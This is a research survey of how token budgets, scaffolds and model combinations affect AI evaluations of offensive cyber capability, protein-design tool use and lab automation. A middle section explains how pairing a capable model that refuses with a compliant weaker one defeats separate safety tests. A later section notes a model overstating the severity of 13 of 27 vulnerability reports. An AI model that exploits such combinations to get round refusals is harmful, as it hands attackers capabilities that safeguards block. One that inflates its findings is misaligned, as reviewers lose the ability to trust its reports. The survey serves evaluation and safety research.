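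The steady gain from each doubling of computing cannot continue indefinitely, because success rates stop at 100% and a model may be unable to do some tasks however much computing it uses. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured agents' progress as they interacted with a task for longer, and found an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line, so the steady gain may hold only over the range that researchers tested.

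Continuing a long attempt can also become less productive than starting a new one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because if ten attempts are compared with one more, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. As their budgets grew, the agents at first improved faster than this but eventually improved more slowly, at a point that varied with the system and the task. With a very large budget, several long attempts may therefore work better than a single one.

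### AISI's cyber experiments

For the March study, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold condensed the earlier part of each attempt to make room for more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

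An evaluator must pay for many attempts, while an attacker may need only one success. Irregular therefore proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost no attempts succeed, and rises again at large budgets, because failed attempts run longer. If success rises logarithmically from zero at some minimum budget, and most attempts fail, the cost per success is lowest at about 2.7 times that minimum. An attacker who can try repeatedly would often save money by stopping each attempt well before the budget that gives the highest success rate.

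AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack in many connected steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special technical skill from the person running the agent. But newer models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. On a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models still averaged fewer than 1.5 steps.

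The July study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, converted success rates on shorter cyber tasks into time horizons. It defined a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one other recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

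Progress also appeared faster with a larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If the trend were 60% steeper than that, time horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

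The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and that only six would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate is an extrapolation. The May study shows the effect of the token budget more directly. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks on every attempt, and when AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

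### Why a limit affects long tasks most

Testing with a fixed token budget understates what models can do on long tasks, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use grew as human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied widely. No model finished the 32-step cyber range, which AISI now estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

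*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse two reasons for rising inference costs. A model may use more compute on the same task, or it may take on larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending. The distinction matters for forecasts, because a model that needs ever more tokens for the same work would eventually become too expensive to use. In both cases, however, a test of whether a released model is dangerous will underestimate the model's capabilities if the test stops too early.

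### Where more computing did not help

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and reanalysed AISI's cyber data. They gave each model a larger compute budget and let it submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, they told the model after each submission whether the answer was correct or what score it had received. They counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct.

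They also calculated what would have happened if each model had divided its largest budget among ten separate attempts, again counting any correct answer:

| Benchmark | Increase in budget per attempt | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from dividing the largest budget among ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
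| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

The averages combine very different results from different models, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already allow many tokens for these tasks. AISI found an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens.

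*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents were not more successful when they used more tokens. This is consistent with AISI's results, because an agent often uses many tokens when a task is hard or the attempt is going badly. To measure the effect of a larger token budget, researchers have to let the same agent continue with the same task.

HealthBench is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Every model stopped improving within the usual compute budget, even though the larger budget was more than 600 times as big. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

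McFadyen and colleagues' results only partly support this. Without feedback, the models often replaced a good medical answer with a worse one, so they evidently had trouble judging their own work. But telling them their scores barely helped, raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.5 points. A model can learn from a score that something is wrong, but not what to change. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, the automated grader may have been unable to detect further improvement, or the scaffold may not have suited the task.

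The large gain on HealthBench from ten separate attempts is less useful than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues converted the scores to pass or fail for this comparison and counted the best of the ten answers. A patient or doctor would have to know which answer was best, and the models had difficulty checking answers. Someone making ten attempts to break into a computer, however, can usually tell if one succeeds.

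### Newer models gain more from extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of OpenAI models and three of Anthropic models, all in the same scaffold. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models generally stopped improving at smaller budgets than their successors. Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. They also needed fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but this gain was less consistent.

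Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget among separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This may be because newer models are better at recovering from mistakes, so starting again wastes useful work.

The benefit of extra inference compute depends partly on the model's training, just as the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model. AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens reflects both better training and the larger token budget.

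More computing at the time of use can partly replace training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the leading models at different levels of training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that reducing training compute tenfold generally requires about 25 times more inference compute, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The comparison uses different models, so other improvements in training may account for some of the difference.

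Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores levelled off in every period studied, whereas most models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving at the largest budgets. This may be because Ruiloba Portilla's comparison over time used mostly academic questions, which give a model little to explore or test, while an agent attacking a network gets new information after every step. Even in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time.

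Some tasks have so far required a better model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict from older models' results which specific tasks a new model will be able to solve.

### Released models, test budgets and falling prices

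Suppose a developer tests a model with 2 million tokens per attempt, finds that it solves 5% of dangerous tasks, and releases it. If it improves with more tokens as in AISI's example, a user who pays for 50 million tokens per attempt will get a 30% success rate from the same model. The developer measured the success rate at 2 million tokens correctly but underestimated what the model could do. If the danger threshold was 20%, the model could already exceed it before release.

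AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens when tracking progress, because using the same limit makes old and new models comparable. Without a limit, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A small token budget can therefore be suitable for measuring a trend even when it is too small for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Another common approach is to raise the budget until the score stops improving. METR (2026) notes that this gives no definite answer if the score never levels off. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and looks for the point where extra tokens no longer help a model complete new tasks. It also hopes to forecast results at high budgets from smaller tests. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 attempts limited to 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation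 took 535 attempts with up to 50 million each. But distinguishing two models is easier than predicting which dangerous tasks either could eventually complete.

Cost is already a weak barrier to giving a model a large computing budget. The news site Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack on AISI's hardest cyber range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so attacking a real company could cost much more.

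The price also varies greatly between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt using 100 million tokens on the 32-step range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two, so these are not prices for the same level of capability.

Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on a group of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 10. Both figures include savings from switching to newer, more efficient models. The price of running one particular model falls more slowly if only better chips, more efficient software and competition between providers reduce it.

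Even so, when a model's success rate rises with the logarithm of its token budget, lower prices raise the success rate predictably. In the example based on AISI's figures, a tenfold fall in price lets a user buy ten times as many tokens for the same money, which adds 18 percentage points to the success rate. If the price fell by the same percentage every year, the success rate at a fixed cost would rise by the same number of points every year, with no change to the model. Once the model reached its plateau, cheaper tokens would give more people access to its best performance but would not improve it further.

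## Models combined with other models and with biological design tools

Once a model stops improving with more tokens, a user can still connect it to something with different abilities, such as another language model or a program that predicts protein shapes. Researchers describe such combinations most openly in harmless fields like medical diagnosis and visual puzzles, and publish less detail in biology because it could help someone do harm.

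### One model in several roles, or several models

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. All the agents can run on the same model, so researchers can compare one model with and without the panel. On its own, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, and the care it ordered cost an estimated $7,850 per case. With the panel, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly at $2,397 per case in one setting and 85.5% at $7,184 in another. The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several developers.

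These costs cover medical care but not computing. A panel that debates each step probably uses more tokens than a single agent, so part of the 11-point gain may come from extra inference compute.

Microsoft published a further study in *Science* in October 2026. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The doctors worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle the difficult cases. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients.

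The comparison with doctors shows how well the whole system performs, but not how much the panel adds to the model. Syzov (2026) writes on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the study's data suggest much of the improvement came from stronger base models, with a further gain from the panel. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases.

The start-up Poetiq also improved a single model, using a scaffold that makes the model refine its answers repeatedly. Poetiq built the scaffold for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro with and without the scaffold.

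*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the best-documented system that combines different models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 write candidate solutions, and the system then uses models to judge them.

| System | Models | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | One | Withheld | 31% | $0.81 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | One | Withheld | 54% | About $31 |
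| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | One | Withheld | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land | Three | Withheld | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | One | Public | 75% | Under $8 |
| Land | Three | Public | 76.1% | $19.69 |

Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points, to 54%, and multiplied the cost by 38. Higher spending does not explain all of the gain. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, scored only 45% despite costing $77.16 per puzzle. The scaffold also worked with Claude Opus 4.5, which reached a similar score at about $60. But the newer GPT-5.2 Pro matched the 54% without the scaffold, at half of Poetiq's price.

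Land's system beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 18.7 points on the withheld puzzles, at about 2.5 times the cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, takes the result as a sign that different models reason in complementary ways. The leaderboard can't establish this, because Land's system also searched for answers and judged them more thoroughly than a single model does. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that on the public puzzles, Poetiq's scaffold with GPT-5.2 alone came within about a point of Land's three models for less than half the price.

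That comparison is rough because Land and Poetiq measured their own scores on the public puzzles, and Land's costs may include waste from the 84% of GPT-5.2 calls that failed. Even so, it suggests that mixing models of similar ability adds little beyond what a good scaffold can get from one of them. Later systems have scored much higher. IntuitionLabs, a company that tracks the results, lists 83 to 85% for the best single models and 95 to 98% for the best combined systems.

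### Why separate safety tests do not add up

Combining models can matter much more when they also differ in which requests they refuse. Developers train their leading models to refuse harmful requests. Many open-weight models are weaker but refuse less, and users can remove their safeguards with a little further training.

Suppose one model could complete a dangerous task 80% of the time but always refuses, while another never refuses but succeeds only 3% of the time. If the danger threshold is 20%, both models pass when tested on a malicious user's requests, with scores of 0% and 3%. A system that combined the first model's ability with the second's willingness to comply could in principle succeed up to 80% of the time. An evaluator who added the two scores, or took the higher one, would still expect 3%.

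*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that two models together succeeded at a harmful coding task 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

The test scores are misleading because a score of 0% can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it refuses to use it. Evaluators can tell which by switching off the model's safeguards, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network. Testing this way shows how much ability the model could contribute when combined with another model, although the other model may not be able to use all of it.

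Testing combinations directly takes far more work than testing each model alone. Thirty models make 435 pairs, and a 31st model adds 30 more. A pair can also become dangerous after both developers have finished testing, because the earlier model could not be tested with the later one. Evaluators would have to choose the pairs that look most worrying and repeat the tests as new models appear.

Models differ in what they refuse, which creates a similar problem even for single questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 542 biology prompts to measure which requests models refuse. Models should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144, which cover ordinary science. The researchers hope developers will adopt a common minimum standard, so that nobody can get from one model what another refuses to provide.

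When someone can put the same question to several models, the share of dangerous questions that get answered depends on how much the models' refusals overlap, as well as on how often each model refuses. Suppose that three models each refuse 90% of dangerous questions. If they all refuse the same ones, 10% of the questions will get an answer from at least one model. If their refusals are independent, the chance that all three refuse a question is 0.9³, or about 73%, so about 27% will get an answer.

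### Language models that operate biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on proteins or genetic sequences instead of text. Some predict protein shapes, and others propose new proteins. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but the tools usually require some programming and a good knowledge of biology. A language model that can operate them could let many more people use them.

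There are many tools to combine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. Of 57 leading tools the survey examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how well language models can use biological design tools. Its *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gave 15 models a protein-design job with potentially harmful uses. The researchers kept the hazardous details secret. The job consisted of a planning task followed by eight stages, and the models attempted each of these ten times. They could search the web and, where a stage required it, run preinstalled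 design software.

Seven of the models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the other eight. Both got perfect scores on four stages in every run. Those stages mostly involved finding information and choosing suitable software. Both models were weakest at the design strategy, which required deciding what to change in the protein and what to leave alone. Gemini 3 Pro fully succeeded at this in three runs out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 4 in two.

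Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 experts in protein design and related fields, who could not use AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the whole job | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The experts had one, four and two hours for these tasks, and some felt short of time. Experts who had used such tools before scored 0.94 on running one, compared with 0.72 for the rest. None of the experts attempted the design strategy, so ABLE doesn't show how far the models fall short of people at the stage that was hardest for the models.

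Two of the open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before calling any tool, a problem unrelated to biology that lowered their scores. Leaving out those runs raises the average score for running the design tool from 0.48 to 0.96 for Kimi K2 and from 0.29 to 0.97 for DeepSeek V3.2. Both are higher than the experts' average, though they rest on only a few runs each. Still, a scaffold that prompted the models to continue might recover much of the difference, as it probably would have for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode.

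### The chance of completing the whole job

Cai and colleagues suggest estimating a model's success on the whole job by multiplying its success rates at the eight stages. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives

1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or just under 3%. It was the only model with at least one success at every stage, so the same calculation gives zero for all the others.

The estimate is very uncertain, because three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is too high in some ways, since each stage started with the correct answers from earlier stages, so mistakes could not spread, and nobody had to install or configure the software. A model working alone might also spend a long time pursuing a bad idea, which the separate stages would have prevented.

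In other ways the estimate is too low. A stage counted as a success only if the score was perfect, a standard that the experts met about half the time when running the design tool and about 30% of the time when choosing results. Each run also allowed only one answer. If someone could recognise a correct answer and let Gemini 3 Pro try each stage up to three times, with the same chance of success each time, the estimate would rise to about 35%. But recognising a good design strategy may take a laboratory experiment, so extra tries would help least at the design strategy stage, where the model most needs help.

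Raising the two weakest stages from 30% to 90% would increase the estimate ninefold, to about 24%. A better base model, a new specialist tool, or a human expert who supplied the strategy could do this. ABLE tested models from 2025, and newer models may already perform better.

### How much the tools add

ABLE does not test models without tools, so it does not show how much the tools contribute. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) compares the performance of 15 newer models with and without tools. The models proposed small changes to proteins in 30 hazardous scenarios, first on their own and then with up to four rounds of feedback from six biological tools. The researchers scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make the altered proteins.

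Without tools, the models' choices were on average 0.359 standard deviations more hazardous than the average change in the measurements. With tools and repeated revision, this rose to 0.475. The share of choices among the most hazardous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with the 10% expected from random choices. The models therefore reached about three-quarters of their final score without tools.

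Some of this modest gain may come from the extra rounds the models had to reconsider, rather than from the tools. The researchers tried to measure that effect by giving models the same number of rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to separate it from the effect of the tools. They also used a low reasoning setting where they could, so the results may understate what the models can do.

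How much a tool helps depends on what the model can do without it. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, a model can make a reasonable guess from what it knows about biology. Some of ABLE's stages require calculations that a language model cannot do reliably by itself, so it may need a specialist tool to succeed.

### From designs to laboratory results

ABLE and *DRYLAB-Bench* run entirely on computers. A promising design may still fail when someone makes the protein. Cai and colleagues left out laboratory tests to avoid creating new risks, so evidence about physical results comes from safer work.

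*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. The proteins were meant to attach to chosen targets, a common step in developing medicines. GPT-6.2 reasoned and wrote code, while specialist biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. The proteins showed signs of binding across five targets. Overall, OpenAI says 11% of the designs bound (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*).

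A laboratory that can make and test dozens of proteins can use a system that is usually wrong, because it needs only one working design. The success rate is for GPT-6.2 combined with the specialist models, and does not show what GPT-6.2 could have done without them. Binding is only one property of a useful protein, and designing a protein that binds is much simpler than designing a working organism. Chan and colleagues write that no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed the result in a laboratory.

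Language models can also direct some of the physical work. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), another SecureBio project, models wrote programs for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine molecular-biology procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved perfect scores in all ten simulated runs. Nine human experts, with up to five hours each, averaged 0.20 out of 1. The study required them to have experience in molecular biology and programming, but not with that robot, so their low scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity with it.

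Liu and colleagues then tried the procedure on a real robot with an older model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant photographed the equipment, told the model where the materials were, and ran its programs. When a program produced an error, the assistant copied the error message to the model, which usually corrected the mistake on the first attempt. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

The model did better with the real robot than it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it often failed to check its work when left alone, whereas the assistant kept sending errors back to it until the program ran. A scaffold could easily do this instead. But a person still had to prepare the equipment and materials, and three successes with a standard procedure and a commercial kit are weak evidence of how the model would do at bench work that requires judgement.

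Other systems do more with less human help. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, which connects language models to a two-armed robot and can grow cell cultures about as well as people do by hand. Such equipment could eventually replace some practical skill, but it would mainly help organisations that can afford and maintain it.

### Trials with human participants

A system's performance on its own poorly predicts how much it helps a person, because the person may already know the answer or be unable to use it. Uplift trials measure that help directly by comparing people with and without access to AI.

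Early trials found little effect. Chan and colleagues summarise an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved accuracy on tasks related to biological threats at most slightly, and not significantly, compared with using the internet alone. In another exercise, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

More recent trials suggest that AI helps much more with computer work than with laboratory work. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly increase the number who completed laboratory tasks related to virology, though novices with access made somewhat more progress on intermediate steps.

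The laboratory trial does not rule out a substantial effect. Marshall and colleagues note that most participants in both groups failed to complete the workflow, which reduced the trial's ability to detect a difference. A trial of this size could miss a doubling of the success rate. If two groups of about 76 people had true completion rates of 5% and 10%, about four people in one group and eight in the other would succeed on average, a gap that chance could easily produce even if AI had no effect.

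Researchers also disagree about how important tacit knowledge is, the practical skill that people learn by doing. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, this barrier is overstated and the trial underestimates the risk. The trial's models were also more than a year behind current ones. However, even with better answers from a language model, participants would still have to do the physical work themselves.

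If a project has a 5% chance of success in the laboratory, its overall chance is at most 5%, however good the computer work becomes. If automation raised the laboratory chance to 50%, the same improvement in the computer work would add ten times as much to the overall chance.

The benefit also depends on who uses the system. Chan and colleagues expect individuals working alone to gain mainly information and help with problems, while a lack of practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can better turn information into results. States and similarly well-resourced groups start with more expertise and may gain less in relative terms. But even a small improvement could matter more when they combine it with assets such as specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

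## What deployed systems and incidents show in cybersecurity

Researchers chose the tasks, tools and budgets in nearly all the experiments so far. Cybersecurity also has a public record of what AI systems have done with real software and against real organisations. Defenders have used these systems to look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), and attackers have used them to break into networks. A model cannot have memorised a vulnerability that nobody knew about, and the software's maintainers can confirm whether it is real. Attackers also decide which tools to combine and how hard to try, and evaluators can only guess at those choices.

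Deployed systems and incidents are a poor guide to how much a scaffold adds to a model, because almost nobody repeats a real search changing only the model or only the scaffold. Companies seldom publish how much they spent or how many attempts failed, and most of those reporting results sell either models or scanners. Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's is hard even on a benchmark, and for real systems it is usually a matter of judgement.

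### An early combination of model and tools

Google's Big Sleep system gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it found its first unknown vulnerability, in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. The base model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was already available to the public. Google's researchers had also narrowed the search by giving the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems.

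The tools let the model run the program and test for possible flaws instead of only reading the code. Google had reported earlier that year that Project Naptime, Big Sleep's predecessor, raised scores on a set of vulnerability tests to as much as 20 times the published results. Naptime added both tools and repeated attempts, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Still, the combination probably accounted for most of what was new in Big Sleep, since anyone could use the same model and nobody had publicly reported a comparable discovery with it. The achievement was modest by later standards, and Google's team thought that a conventional automated testing tool built for that program would probably have done at least as well.

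### A stronger model in the same scaffold

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

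They used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier searches. The model first rates each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the agent then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and can read the code, run the program and test suspected flaws. A final agent reviews the reports and discards trivial ones.

Because the scaffold stayed the same, the new model's contribution is easier to see. In one test, models had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, for known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, which Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports as 72.4% of 250 attempts. In another test, each model made one attempt at each of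 about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, and Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

Nearly all of this jump in writing exploits therefore came from the base model. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for the task and attributes the jump to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports the finding with about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. On a combined index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

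It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on the search. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Carlini and colleagues ran the scaffold a thousand times for just under $20,000. The run that found the most important flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

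Several people have also questioned the number of discoveries. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. Help Net Security notes that no human has checked most of the findings, and that in a separate set of 27, the model overstated the severity of 13. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* adds that without the unfiltered output's false-alarm rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the published examples are typical. These doubts matter less for the exploit tests, where a program either works or fails.

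### The claim that the system matters more

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort challenged it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. He isolated the relevant code for flaws from Anthropic's announcement and showed it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

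Fort concluded from this and AISLE's own experience that "the moat is the system, not the model" (a moat is an advantage competitors cannot easily copy). He divides security work into jobs such as choosing which code to examine, recognising a flaw, ruling out false alarms and writing a repair. Models that do well at one job often do badly at another. Since cheap models can recognise many flaws, a company can use them to examine every file instead of relying on an expensive model to look in the right places.

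The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on subtle arithmetic, was much harder. One of the eight models explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third called the code robust. Fort did not test whether any of the models could write a working exploit. When he asked them to plan one for FreeBSD, none found the inventive step that Mythos Preview had used, although some suggested alternatives that nobody tested.

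### Isolated code and false alarms

The main weakness of Fort's test is that the models were given the relevant code and did not have to find it themselves. The prompts also included background information, and the OpenBSD prompt drew attention to the kind of arithmetic involved. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a good scaffold would supply similar context.

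Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measures how much isolating the relevant code helped. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, gave five publicly available models the whole files containing the two flaws and asked each model eight times per file to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. When Semgrep showed it only the relevant function, a short section of the file, it identified most of the problem in seven of eight attempts and all of it in the other. All three leading closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt when shown only the relevant function.

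A reader then pointed out that one of AISLE's small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the developers had repaired it. Fort repeated the test on the repaired code, and most of the models failed. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, raised a false alarm in all three attempts.

False alarms matter because serious flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all five but wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms. If a better scaffold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, only about ten remain, and a small team can check them all. The model with the better scaffold is far more useful even if it misses one of the five flaws.

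### AISLE's scanner

Fort's reply was to build a scanner that searches without being told where to look. As described by Fort, in *System Over Model*, one model call writes a short briefing on each file, a second looks for flaws, and several further rounds try to rule out false alarms. The model can search the rest of the code for a word or name, but it cannot run anything. The scanner examined the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. For the three models that took part in both of Fort's tests, the results were:

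| Model | Flaw found: isolated function | Flaw found: scanner | Repair recognised: isolated function | Repair recognised: scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

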